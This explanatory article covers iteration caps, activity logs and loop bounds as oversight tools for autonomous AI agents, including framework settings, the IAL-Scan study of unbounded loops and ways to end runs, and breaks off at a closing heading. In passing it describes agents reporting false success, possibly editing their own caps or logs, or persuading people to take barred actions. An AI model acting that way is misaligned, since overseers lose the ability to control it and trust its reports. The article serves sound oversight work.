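# Iteration limits and tool-call logs in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

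## How an agent loop works and why it is capped and logged

An autonomous AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it act, for example by reading and writing files, clicking through web pages, or sending messages. It works on a task in small steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. The people who run such agents usually cannot watch every step, so two common oversight measures are an iteration cap, which sets a maximum number of steps, and a log, which automatically records the agent's actions and their results. A programmer can add simple versions of both in a few lines of code. However, an agent can stop well short of its cap, leave a complete log, and still report success on a task it got wrong.

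### The loop

An agent has two parts. The model takes in text (sometimes images too) and produces text, and on its own it can do nothing else. Around it sits the harness, which is ordinary software. When people say that a model "uses a tool", they mean that the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which names a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the text that the model will see next, and calls the model again. This repeated cycle is the agent loop. In outline:

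```
messages, turn = [task], 0
while turn < MAX_TURNS:              # turn counter against the cap
    turn = turn + 1
    reply = call_model(messages)     # model call
    log(turn, reply)                 # log write
    messages.append(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls is empty:    # stop test
        return reply.text            # final report
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = execute(call)       # tool execution
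        log(turn, call, result)      # log write
        messages.append(result)      # appended result
return "stopped at the cap"
```

One pass through the `while` loop is a turn (many sources write "iteration" or "step"), and everything from the task to the `return` is a run. The list `messages` holds the model's entire input: the task, the model's earlier replies, and the results of its tool calls. In this design the model keeps nothing between model calls, so if the harness fails to append a result, that result never reaches the model.

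Real harnesses vary in the details, but their basic structure is fairly stable. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a question-answering system that browsed the web through text commands. Its harness gave the model a fresh written summary of the situation at each step instead of a growing list. The pseudocode for a more recent browsing agent, in *BrowserAgent* (2025), has a model call, a stop command, an action count that the software checks against a maximum, and a run identifier sent with each call to the tool server.

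### A small task in three turns

Suppose the task is "Copy the total from march.txt into total.txt" and the cap is ten turns.

In turn 1, the harness sends the model a single message containing the task. The model replies with a call to `read_file` with the argument `march.txt`. Because the reply contains a tool call, the stop test fails and the run continues. The harness reads the file, logs its contents and appends them to the message list.

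In turn 2, the model's input contains the task, its earlier request and the text of an invoice. The model outputs another tool call, `write_file`, with the arguments `total.txt` and `412.50`. The harness writes the file and the function returns "ok". The call and the "ok" go into the log and the list.

In turn 3 the model replies in plain text that the total, 412.50, is now in total.txt. The reply contains no tool call, so the harness ends the run and passes the reply to the user as the final report. The counter is at three out of ten.

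With a cap of two, the harness would have stopped the run just after the file was in place. The work would have been complete, but the user would have received no report of it. Careful evaluators therefore distinguish reaching the cap from failing the task. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests web agents under a fixed cap of 40 actions and a time limit. Its evaluator scores the final state of the backend, the data behind the website, so a run that exhausts its budget does not automatically count as a failure.

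### The model decides when to stop

In the invoice run, the model's reply was the harness's only signal that the task was finished. Agent loops normally work this way. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave its model an explicit action for ending a task, `finish[answer]`. In the 40-action tests, the agent ends a run by sending the user a message or by reporting that the task is infeasible. A loop without a counter has no other stopping condition, so it continues if the model never produces such a signal.

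*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from working code in a project called bisheng. One function calls a model repeatedly for as long as the reply's status is "tool_calls", which means the model has requested a tool. When the model requests a web search, the function appends the request to the message history and calls the model again with the longer history. The loop ends if the model stops requesting tools, and presumably it usually does. But this path has no iteration limit or timeout, so the length and cost of the run depend on what the model returns. The paper calls the general failure an infinite agentic loop. Popular agent frameworks offer settings to prevent it, but a developer can leave them out or put them in the wrong place.

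The counter in the pseudocode works differently because the harness controls it. The model neither increments the counter nor sets the limit, so if the limit is 10 turns, it can't argue its way to an eleventh. The harness also writes the log as it runs the loop, so each tool call is recorded whether or not the model mentions it in its final report.

How well this separation holds depends on the agent's tools. An agent with access to the harness's own files could in principle change the limit or edit the log. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, raises the broader worry that an agent barred from some action by a hard-coded restriction might email a person and persuade them to take it instead.

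### What the cap is for

An iteration cap limits how much an agent can do before someone checks on it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warns that, with no human in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession and do significant damage before anyone notices. With a cap of ten, the harness will not start an eleventh turn, however badly the loop is going. Any of the first ten turns can still do harm, since an agent can delete a folder in a single turn. The cap also depends on someone checking the agent when it stops, so a script that restarts the agent each time it reaches the cap defeats the purpose.

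The earliest caps in this line of work served more modest purposes. Browsing in WebGPT ended when the model issued a command to end it, collected references up to a maximum total length, or reached a maximum number of actions, which Nakano and colleagues set at 100 for their evaluations. Invalid commands also counted towards the action limit, so a model that produced gibberish would still run out of actions.

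ReAct established the pattern that many later agents follow, in which the model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation of the result. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for questions that required several Wikipedia pages and five for checking factual claims, because more steps did not improve the results. Among the runs that reached a correct answer, only 0.84% took the full seven steps on the first task and 1.33% the full five on the second. They also describe a frequent error in which the model repeats the same thoughts and actions and cannot get out of the loop. In this setup a cap mostly saves computation, because the model could only look things up in Wikipedia, in two ways, or finish, so a runaway agent could do little more than waste time.

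The risk of an agent running indefinitely grew in spring 2023 with AutoGPT and BabyAGI, free programs that took a broad goal from the user and left the model to work out the tasks. BabyAGI's script was an infinite loop by design. It took the first task from a list, had the model carry it out, stored the result, and used that result to create new tasks and reorder the list. Because the list kept refilling, the program had no natural end point, and its instructions warned that running it continuously could result in high usage of the paid model service. Fortune (2023) reported that users paid for each call to OpenAI's models, and named the continuous loop as one of the programs' risks.

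According to its usage notes, AutoGPT had a more cautious mode that paused after each action so the user could authorise one command, authorise the next N commands together, or exit. Authorising N commands amounts to a cap that the user sets and has to renew. A separate "continuous mode" removed this approval step. The documentation advised against using it because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". That warning covers unauthorised actions as well as computing costs.

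Shavit and colleagues recommend that companies operating agents make them periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them, to limit accidents from agents that run for unintentionally long periods without supervision. They add that such limits make agents less useful, and that operators have to weigh this against the reduction in risk. Their proposal goes further than the `while` line in the pseudocode because reaching the limit triggers a human review, and the reviewer needs a record of what the agent did.

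### What the log is for

A log lets someone find out what happened without relying on the agent's own account. Shavit and colleagues caution that asking an agent to justify its behaviour after the fact is likely to produce confabulated reasoning. The final report deserves some of the same suspicion, since the model also generates that text about its own work. A log entry for a tool call instead comes from the harness, which ran a function such as `write_file` and recorded its arguments and what it returned.

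Chan and colleagues define activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and say their main use is investigating incidents. With a log, an investigator can trace the source of a harm and tie the agent's behaviour to specific choices by the user. The companies that run agents are well placed to keep these logs because the inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design an AI agent to record its activities automatically and in detail, which nobody can do with a person acting on someone's behalf.

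Readable records were part of the appeal of agents from early on. Yao and colleagues argued that people could inspect ReAct's written thoughts to see why it acted, and could distinguish what the model had looked up from what it had supplied itself. AutoGPT wrote activity and error logs to a folder. In the OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues treat such records as a safety practice, under the heading of legibility. They recommend that operators give the user a ledger of the agent's actions, which they describe as a lighter touch than asking for approval each time because it can cover many more actions without slowing the agent down. Since a ledger lets the user catch a mistake only after the agent has made it, they want actions reviewed this way to be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

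Unlike the cap, which takes effect even if nobody is watching, a log is useful only once someone reads it. Shavit and colleagues concede that users may not have time to go through logs at the speed or scale they would like. People often read a trace, which is the log as an interface displays it and may shorten or summarise the underlying record.

### Visible failures and confident errors

How much a cap or a log helps depends on how the run goes wrong. *BrowserForge* (2026) sorted 100 runs of a small web-browsing agent by outcome. In 29 of them, the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page did not change. Another 8 reached the 30-step limit. A short program could detect either failure without any information about the task, by comparing successive actions or reading the step counter, and a person reading the log would spot a click loop in seconds.

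A confident error is a wrong result that the agent presents as correct, with no sign of failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using an interface for supervising a web agent. One task was to add a pizza from a particular restaurant to an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

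A run like that ends the same way as a successful one, because the stop test in the pseudocode checks whether the reply contains a tool call and cannot check whether the reply is true. Any count of runs by how they ended has the same limitation. In *BrowserForge*, only 11 of the 100 runs are labelled "Task completed", which means that the agent issued a finish command or gave a final answer. Some of those answers may have been wrong.

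Suppose the invoice in the example shows two totals, 412.50 before tax and 495.00 after, and the user wanted the second. All three turns run as before, and the agent saves the wrong total. The cap plays no part, because the run ends at turn 3 of 10. The log is complete and accurate, but the "ok" from `write_file` confirms only that the file exists, not that the number is right. The evidence of the mistake is in the invoice text, which the harness recorded in turn 1. To find it, a reader has to open that entry, notice the second total and know which one the user meant, even though the final report gives no reason to look. In the pizza case, even a close reading of the list of items would not have been enough, because the list itself was wrong and the participant needed to check the cart.

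Confident errors are therefore harder for oversight to catch than visible failures, which alert the reviewer that something needs attention and often show roughly where. To catch a confident error, the reviewer has to doubt the result unprompted and know what a correct one would look like. Chan and colleagues note that a malfunction may not be immediately apparent, especially to users who lack expertise in the task, and those users often have the strongest reason to hand it to an agent.

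## What an iteration cap counts and which loops it covers

The counter in the pseudocode goes up by one each time the harness calls the model. Most agent frameworks, the libraries that supply a ready-made harness, let developers cap a similar count. But in one turn an agent might read a single file or send forty emails, and the agent often runs inside another loop that has its own counter or none. A cap of 20 therefore means little unless the reader knows what the harness counts and which loops can repeat without adding to the count.

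### Turns, tool calls and steps

TanStack's *maxIterations*, a reference page for an iteration cap in a TypeScript library, defines the cap as a limit on model turns, not tool calls. A single turn can contain many parallel calls. If the cap is ten and the model requests forty email sends in its first reply, the harness sends all forty emails and counts one turn.

Anthropic gives an example for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, in which Claude fixes some failing tests. Claude runs the tests in turn 1, reads two files in turn 2, edits one of them and reruns the tests in turn 3, and reports success in turn 4, for a total of five tool calls in four turns. The SDK can run read-only calls from the same turn in parallel and runs calls that change something one after another, but neither affects the turn count.

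Under Anthropic's current description of the `max_turns` setting, the closing text-only reply counts as a turn, so this run needs a cap of four. With a cap of three, it would end without a report, as the invoice run would with a cap of two. Under an earlier description from Anthropic, only turns that use tools counted, so three would be enough. It isn't clear whether the software changed or only the wording.

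LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, counts "super-steps". It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes do the work and whose edges determine which node runs next. LangChain defines a super-step so that nodes running in parallel share one, while nodes running in sequence take one each. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user named nirgi was puzzled that a run with a limit of 50 had made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without hitting it.

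Another forum member read the source code and worked out why. Each model call takes one step, and each round of tool calls takes one step however many calls it contains, so the run used only about 34 steps. Certain small functions that a developer can attach before or after the model call also take a step each on every turn. By this member's formula, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in a bare agent, but only 12 if one such function runs before each call and another after it. This is one person's reading of the code, not official documentation, but it fits the numbers in the thread. If it is right, adding one function that only writes a line to a file can reduce the number of model calls allowed under the same limit by about a third.

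A harness can also count tool calls directly, so forty emails sent one per call count as forty. LangChain offers separate limits for model calls and tool calls. A tool-call limit can apply to one named tool, so a developer could allow a single payment and leave file reads unlimited.

By default, once the agent has used up its calls, this tool-call cap blocks any further ones, returns an error message for each, and lets the run continue, leaving the model to decide when to end it. A model that keeps requesting the blocked tool keeps the loop going, using one model call per attempt, until some other limit stops it. The developer can choose to end the run or raise an error instead. A tool-call cap cannot stop a loop in which the model requests no tools, such as one that calls the model again whenever its reply is empty.

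### Tokens, time and money

Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Strands Agents, another toolkit, has optional caps on turns, output tokens and total tokens. A token cap will stop an agent that keeps pulling in huge documents, while a turn cap may take much longer to do so. But a token cap does little to limit the consequences of an agent's actions, since a command to delete a folder takes only a few tokens.

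Token caps are also approximate. The Strands harness checks the total at the start of each pass through the loop, so a single turn can exceed the cap, and any tools the model has already requested finish running before the check. Spending caps have a similar lag. Anthropic's SDK can count the cost of a response only after it arrives, so a run can exceed its budget by that cost plus whatever any subagents (agents that the main agent has started) spend before they stop. The SDK calculates cost from token usage, so the budget does not cover charges from a tool's actions, such as renting a server or buying a plane ticket.

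Of these units, only time keeps increasing when a tool call never returns, because the agent starts no new turns, makes no new calls and uses no more tokens. But a time limit helps only if it can interrupt the hung call. In Strands, a developer can run a timer that cancels the agent after, for example, 30 seconds. The harness checks for cancellation only at certain points, and in the Python version most tools that are already running finish first, so this timer would not free an agent from a hung tool. A timeout on the individual tool call would, and *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, describes one. Time is also a poor measure of how much an agent has done, since a fast agent can change hundreds of records in a minute and a slow website can use up the time allowed for a run that is going well.

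### Defaults

Several of these frameworks impose no limit unless the developer sets one. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase" can lead to long runs. It recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production.

Others set a default limit. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a page in the reference for its core library, gives a default of 25. By the forum member's arithmetic, 25 steps would cover only about 12 model calls. When a graph runs out of steps, LangGraph raises an error, which LangChain documents in *GraphRecursionError*. The error usually comes from an accidental cycle between two nodes, according to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, but a complex graph can reach the default in normal use. OpenAI's guide explains `max_turns` without giving its default, but a third-party copy of the SDK's documentation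 for version 0.6.0, hosted by Tessl, shows it as 10.

| Setting | Unit | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, model-call limit | model calls | none | ends the run; can raise an error instead |
| LangChain, tool-call limit | individual tool calls | none | blocks further calls; the model continues |
| LangGraph, `recursion_limit` | super-steps | 25 (LangChain's core reference) | raises an error |
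| OpenAI Agents SDK, `max_turns` | turns | 10 (Tessl's copy) | raises an error, or returns a fallback message the developer has written |
| Anthropic, `max_turns` | turns, including the final reply | none | returns an error result with no final report |
| Anthropic, `max_budget_usd` | dollars of model usage | none | returns an error result; stops background subagents |
| Strands Agents, `limits` | turns, output tokens or total tokens | none | stops before the next turn and gives the reason |

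The limit set in a developer's code is not always the one in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a user named rkauf reported setting LangGraph's limit to 100, which worked on a local machine, but the same app still failed at 25 on LangGraph's hosting service. The error was noticeable because the app stopped too early. If the limit in force were instead higher than the one the developer set, the app would seem to work normally until a loop ran past the intended limit.

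Every counter also resets at some point. Strands resets its count each time a program calls the agent. LangChain offers a limit per run, which resets with each new user message, and a limit per conversation, which needs saved state to carry the count over. In Anthropic's SDK, a user message that is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit gets a new allowance of turns, but the spending total carries over between messages. A program that sends an agent a stream of messages can therefore run it for far more turns in total than the cap without triggering the cap.

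A cap can also run outside the agent. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps in a proxy, a server between the agent and the model provider. With its example settings, the proxy refuses further model calls once a session has made 25 calls or spent $5. A bug in the agent's own loop can't skip this check. The check works only if each call carries a session identifier, which the operator can make compulsory. The counters expire after an hour by default, so a harness that keeps retrying after refusals could presumably get a fresh allowance eventually.

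### Agents that start other agents

When an agent can start subagents, their caps multiply. Suppose a main agent is capped at 30 turns and can start four subagents per turn, each capped at 20 turns. The system can then take 30 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 subagent turns, in addition to the main agent's 30. The configuration doesn't list the 2,400 figure, because it results from the other limits and nobody chose it.

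If each of those 120 subagents may also start four agents per turn, together they can start 9,600 agents at the next level. At 20 turns each, these can add 192,000 turns without any agent exceeding its cap.

LangGraph has a similar problem with nested graphs. *LangGraph’s Execution Model is Trickier Than You Might Think*, a post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, explains that a nested graph keeps its own count of super-steps, while the outer graph treats the whole nested graph as part of one step. If both have a limit of 25 and every outer step runs the nested graph once, the nested graph can take 625 steps in total.

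A single total shared by all the agents does limit the whole tree. In Anthropic's budget, subagents' spending counts towards the same figure as the main agent's. Once that figure reaches the cap, any attempt to start another subagent fails, and the SDK stops those still running in the background. The documentation describes no such feature for the turn cap, so a developer who wants to limit total turns across a tree would probably have to build a shared counter.

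### How tokens grow with turns

Turns differ in cost as well as in content, and late turns cost the most. In the basic design the harness resends the whole history with every model call. Let *s* be the number of tokens in the starting context (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) and *a* the number that each turn adds. The model then reads *s* tokens in turn 1, *s* + *a* in turn 2, and *s* + (*k* − 1)*a* in turn *k*. Over *n* turns the input adds up to

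n·s + a·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of *n*. With a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more per turn, 50 turns use 250,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.7 million input tokens, and 100 turns use 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million. Raising the cap from 50 to 100 therefore doubles the number of actions the agent can take and nearly quadruples the input tokens it can use.

Subagents reduce this effect because each starts with a short history and, in Anthropic's design, passes only its final response back to the main agent. On the same figures, a subagent that runs for 20 turns reads 480,000 tokens. The 120 subagents in the earlier example would together read 57.6 million tokens, far less than one agent would read over 2,400 turns in a single history, if any model could hold a history that long.

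Prompt caching lowers the price of those tokens but not their number. When an input begins with the same text as an earlier call, the provider can reuse its earlier work and charge less for that part. Suppose the discount is 90%, storing the text is free, and the cache covers the entire earlier history. Each token then costs full price the first time it is read and a tenth of that on every later reading. The 100-turn run costs as much as about 1.2 million full-price tokens, and the 50-turn run as much as about 0.36 million. That is a large saving, but doubling the number of turns still more than triples the cost.

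The savings depend largely on how much of the input is cached. Anthropic says its SDK automatically caches the system prompt, the tool definitions and a file of standing instructions. If the cache covered only the 5,000-token starting context, the 100-turn run would still cost the equivalent of nearly 10 million tokens, because almost all of its input is history.

Shortening the history does more to slow the growth. When the conversation nears the maximum length the model can accept, Anthropic's SDK replaces older messages with a summary. This limits the input to each turn, so over a long run total input grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. However, specific instructions from early in the run may be lost, possibly including those that told the agent what not to do.

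### Loops outside the cap

A cap with the right unit and a sensible value can still be in the wrong place. Hou and colleagues built a tool to search for such cases in published code. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering costly actions, or actions that enlarge the agent's stored state, without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is any route by which the result of one action leads the program to act again, such as a `while` statement, a retry after an error, or one agent handing work to another. "Infinite" here means that nothing in the code guarantees the loop will end.

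An effective bound, in this sense, is a limit that is certain to stop the repeated path whatever the model or its tools return. By this standard, the web-search loop in bisheng has an exit but no effective bound. A turn cap is an effective bound on the loop that increments it, and not necessarily on anything around it:

```
approved = False
while not approved:                        # no limit here
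    draft = run_agent(task, max_turns=20)
    approved, feedback = evaluate(draft)
    task = task + feedback
```

The agent inside this loop can take at most 20 turns per run. But each time the evaluator rejects a draft, the program restarts the agent with its counter at zero, so ten rejected drafts can take up to 200 turns. If the evaluator is a model with a standard the agent can't meet, the loop continues until someone notices or the money runs out. Hou and colleagues use this kind of arrangement as their example of a cap that does not cover the relevant path. Replacing `while not approved` with a limit of three attempts would limit the total to 60 turns.

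A retry loop, even a bounded one, multiplies the number of tool attempts possible under an iteration cap. By default, LangChain's retry component makes up to three attempts at a failed tool call, with no model call in between. Ten turns with four tool calls each could therefore produce up to 120 attempts. If a tool sends a message and then reports an error, each retry may send the message again.

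The opposite arrangement, an uncounted loop inside a counted one, can fail too. One of the confirmed cases is a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. Simplified, the code is:

```
while True:                                # no limit here
    result = call_model(messages)
    if result has no tool calls and no text:
        messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
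    else:
        return result
```

Retrying after an empty reply is reasonable, because models occasionally return nothing and asking again usually helps. If empty replies came at random, one time in twenty, three in a row would happen once in 8,000 attempts and nobody would notice the missing limit. But if an input produces an empty reply every time, each retry adds a message to the history and incurs the cost of another, longer model call, with no retry cap or timeout to end the loop. Hou and colleagues also consider a malicious user who can't change the code but can choose the prompts or documents the agent receives, and who could look for such an input.

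The function takes a state and returns an update to it, as a LangGraph node does. If it runs as a node, LangGraph's step limit won't stop the `while` loop, because the limit counts super-steps and the whole loop runs inside one.

### How IAL-Scan searches for uncovered loops

The tool, IAL-Scan, analyzes Python code without running it. It translates each project into a common set of facts, such as model calls, loop conditions, limits and additions to the message history, because the frameworks express these differently. It then uses these facts to build a graph of which pieces of code can lead to which others, and looks for cycles. It keeps cycles that the program can reach and that contain an action that is costly or adds to the program's state. It discards ordinary loops, such as one that steps through pages of search results.

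For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether the loop repeats: a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, or something outside the program. Then it checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to the whole path. It counts framework defaults and limits that depend on a configuration setting, but not limits that are elsewhere in the program or that the developer has disabled. Finally, a language model (GPT-5.5) reviews the candidates and may remove some but not add any.

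Hou and colleagues ran this on 6,549 repositories. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model cut these to 74 findings. Two authors independently reviewed each finding, agreeing on 94.6% before discussion, and confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects. They confirmed a finding if the code contained a repeated path whose continuation depended on runtime behavior and no strong limit covered that path, even if nobody had seen the agent loop without stopping.

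| Failure pattern | Findings | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after an error or rejected output, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

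Retry loops top the list and are easy to overlook because a developer writing one is thinking about a parsing error, not about how the agent stops. For example, the LiteRAG program asks a model for a plan, ignores replies it can't parse, and asks again until it gets a plan it accepts.

LangGraph accounts for 23 of the findings, more than any other framework, even though its default step limit should stop a simple cycle between nodes. Loops inside a node would explain some of the cases, and developers may have raised the limit in others. A few of these loops may also stop in practice despite being labeled "infinite".

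All six false positives contained a real loop with a working limit. In one, the limit was a framework default of three iterations. In two others, it was a step setting or a fallback counter outside the body of the loop. The tool missed these limits, but people reading the code found them, so a developer checking whether a loop is safe may have to trace the counter by hand.

To look for failures that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues gave the same task to a coding agent that could explore each repository and a language model that read files one at a time. They reviewed 239 places that only these alternatives had flagged and found 7 genuine failures. The true number of missed failures could be higher, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate. Nobody searched the other 6,285 for missed loops, and the coding agent hit its time or error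 limit in 75 of the projects it examined. The language-model filter's results also vary from run to run. Two repeats on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

Dividing 47 by 6,549 gives 0.7%, but the share of deployed agents with the problem could be higher or lower. The corpus contains only public Python projects that were built with one of eight frameworks and have at least one star on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many companies keep their agents' code private, and a public project may have no users. A deployed agent may also have protection that its repository does not show, such as a spending limit on the provider's account or a hosting service that ends long-running jobs. On the other hand, the tool misses some loops, and the search excluded code in other languages or with hand-built harnesses.

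## Where to set the cap and what happens when it is reached

Once a cap covers the right loop, the developer has to choose a number. A cap that is too low cuts off work that would have succeeded, while one that is too high lets a stuck agent keep spending money until it reaches the limit. The developer also has to decide what the harness does at the limit, which can matter more than the number. Depending on that choice, the same stuck run could end with an error message, a guess that looks like an answer, or a half-changed database.

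### Choosing the number from past runs

The usual advice is to measure how many iterations the job takes and set the cap a little higher. In *APDMem*, Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) recommend running an agent on a representative sample of tasks and setting the cap near the 95th to 99th percentile of the number of iterations, so that it cuts short only about 1% to 5% of runs. They capped their own agent, which answers questions by searching a user's old conversations, at 20 iterations, and nearly all queries finished before reaching the cap.

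Suppose a developer makes 1,000 trial runs with a generous cap of 100 turns. Of these, 900 succeed and the other 100 loop until they reach the cap. Among the successful runs, the 95th percentile is 19 turns and the 99th is 31. A cap of 19 would therefore cut off 45 successful runs, while a cap of 31 would cut off 9. The higher cap saves 36 tasks, but each of the 100 looping runs wastes 12 more turns, or 1,200 in total. That is about 33 wasted turns for each task saved, which is worthwhile for some jobs but not for others.

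The percentile should come from successful runs only. In this example the looping runs are the longest tenth, so the 95th percentile of all 1,000 runs is 100, which is the trial cap. A trial cap that is too low makes the percentile too low, because tasks that needed more turns never count as successes.

A cap also tends to cut off particular kinds of tasks. A customer-service agent might handle refunds in about 5 turns and disputes in about 25. If disputes make up 4% of the work, the 95th percentile is about 5 turns, and a cap set there would stop every dispute. Separate caps for refunds and disputes would avoid this.

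Extra iterations often help less than one might expect. *AgentDRC* (2026) tests an agent that fixes rule violations in chip layouts, where one iteration is a full pass through several cooperating agents. Its single-attempt success rate was 25.2% with a cap of four iterations, 30.4% with six, 28.3% with eight and 30.4% with ten. Raising the cap from four to ten more than doubled the cost, from $0.041 to $0.093. When the agent started in the right direction, it tended to succeed within six iterations, and when it started in the wrong one, it rarely recovered.

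There is only thin evidence that raising the cap can reduce task success. In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests agents connected to real tool servers, task success was 24.53% with a cap of 10, 30.19% with caps of 15 and 20, and 24.53% again with a cap of 30. The paper attributes the drop at 30 to excessive reasoning. But these percentages match 13 and 16 successes out of 53 tasks, so the drop may be a difference of only three tasks.

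*Elastic Horizon* (2026) compares percentiles directly, but for training agents, not running them. Its software adjusts the step limit as training proceeds. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the agent succeeded on 39.47% of tasks when the limit followed the 90th percentile, 38.38% with the 95th, 36.0% with the maximum and 24.12% with the median. These scores are weaker support for a high percentile than they appear to be, because something other than the final limit can evidently move the result by about 14 points. When the paper varied the headroom added to the limit, two settings that ended at almost the same limit (28.1 and 28.7 steps) scored 39.47% and 25.87%.

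### A step-limit experiment with warnings

*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests both the size of a limit and what happens as the agent approaches it. The agent answers questions about long videos by calling tools that, for example, transcribe speech or read on-screen text. The harness counts "node executions", and a tool call usually takes three, so the default limit of 125 allows about 42 tool calls.

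The harness warns the model when it has used 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit. Each warning includes the remaining budget and instructions to stop redundant checks, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer. When the remaining budget can't cover another round of tool calls, the harness disables all tools and the model has to answer with the evidence it has.

Yang and colleagues selected 217 questions to which an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had returned no answer, typically because it looped until it ran out of context. They then ran the experiment on these questions with a different model, Kimi K2.6. The resulting rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the questions were selected for failure. With Claude Opus 4.6, every run on the five benchmarks the questions came from ended with an answer.

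| Step limit | Approximate tool calls | Accuracy | Mean tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 41.9% | 37,500 |
| 100 | 33 | 42.9% | 37,800 |
| 125 | 42 | 43.8% | 42,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 42.9% | 44,700 |

Yang and colleagues chose a limit of 125 because accuracy peaked there. But a limit of 125 produced only four more correct answers than a limit of 75, and the 95% confidence intervals, each about 13 points wide, overlap almost completely. Doubling the limit from 75 to 150 raised token use by only 19%, presumably because many runs ended well before the limit. On this evidence, a limit of 75 would have been about as good and used slightly fewer tokens.

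The warnings seem to have mattered more than the limit. With them, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, token use fell by about 12%, and every run returned an answer, whereas 32 of the 217 runs without warnings returned none. The warnings may not account for all of the improvement, because the comparison may have switched off the forced answer as well. Of the 32 failed runs, 29 had exhausted their budget, and the forced answer should have produced an answer in those runs if it was still on.

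### Four ways to end a run at the limit

When an agent reaches its cap, the harness can raise an error, force an answer, save the agent's state so it can resume, or hand the task to a person. The differences are easiest to see in a task that changes something. Suppose an agent is moving 200 customers from an old billing system to a new one. For each customer, it opens a new account and then closes the old one. It reaches its cap just after opening the new account for customer 120.

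**Raising an error** tells the user at once that the job is unfinished. But customer 120 now has two open accounts and may receive two bills, which an error message that reads only "limit reached" doesn't show. If someone simply runs the job again, the agent could open duplicate accounts for the first 119 customers as well. A hard stop leaves external systems as they were after the agent's last action, and the cap is set without regard to where it would be safe to stop.

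Reserving some turns for finishing up can reduce this problem. With a cap of 500 turns, the harness could warn the agent at turn 480 to finish the current customer, start no more, and list the rest. The hard stop at 500 would still apply if the agent ignored the warning.

**Forcing an answer** gives the user something to read, but the model has to write it without being able to check or repair its work further. In the billing case, it could accurately report that 119 customers are done and one is half done, or it could confidently but wrongly report that the migration is complete. The wrong report would also hide from the user that the run hit a limit.

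The video experiment gives a rough idea of how many right and wrong answers replace the blanks when warnings are on. Without warnings, the system answered 76 of 217 questions correctly (35.0%), got 109 wrong and left 32 unanswered. With warnings, it got 95 right and 122 wrong. The net effect was to replace 32 blanks with 19 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. The benchmark counts a blank as wrong, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it, though a user who would act on a wrong answer might reasonably prefer a blank.

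Software can also produce an answer without the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs from one multi-agent system. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter caused a crash, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A harness can avoid misleading the user this way if it accepts "unfinished" as an answer and adds the reason for stopping to the report, outside the text the model writes.

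**Saving state and resuming** suits long jobs that no one is waiting for. The agent would continue with customer 120 and close the old account. This works only if the saved state matches the outside world. If the harness last saved just before the agent opened the new account, the resumed agent will open a second one. Wang and colleagues report that, in current frameworks, an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat completed actions, including payments. Ordinary software guards against this by giving each request an identifier, so the receiving service can reject a duplicate. But an agent's model writes the request again after resuming, and the new version may differ enough that the identifiers don't match.

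Resuming a run also preserves any flaws in the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs, and estimated that restoring the agent to just before its first serious fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have made the same mistake. No human checked these judgments, so the exact numbers are tentative. Even so, a developer who resumes runs automatically should at least check why they hit the limit, and should cap the number of resumptions.

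**Handing over to a person** is the only one of the four options that involves someone who can see both billing systems and decide what to do about customer 120. It is also the slowest, and it fails if the person approves every continuation without reviewing it. A handover is probably excessive for a question about a video, but it seems worth the delay when a run has already changed customer accounts.

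### Stopping when progress stops

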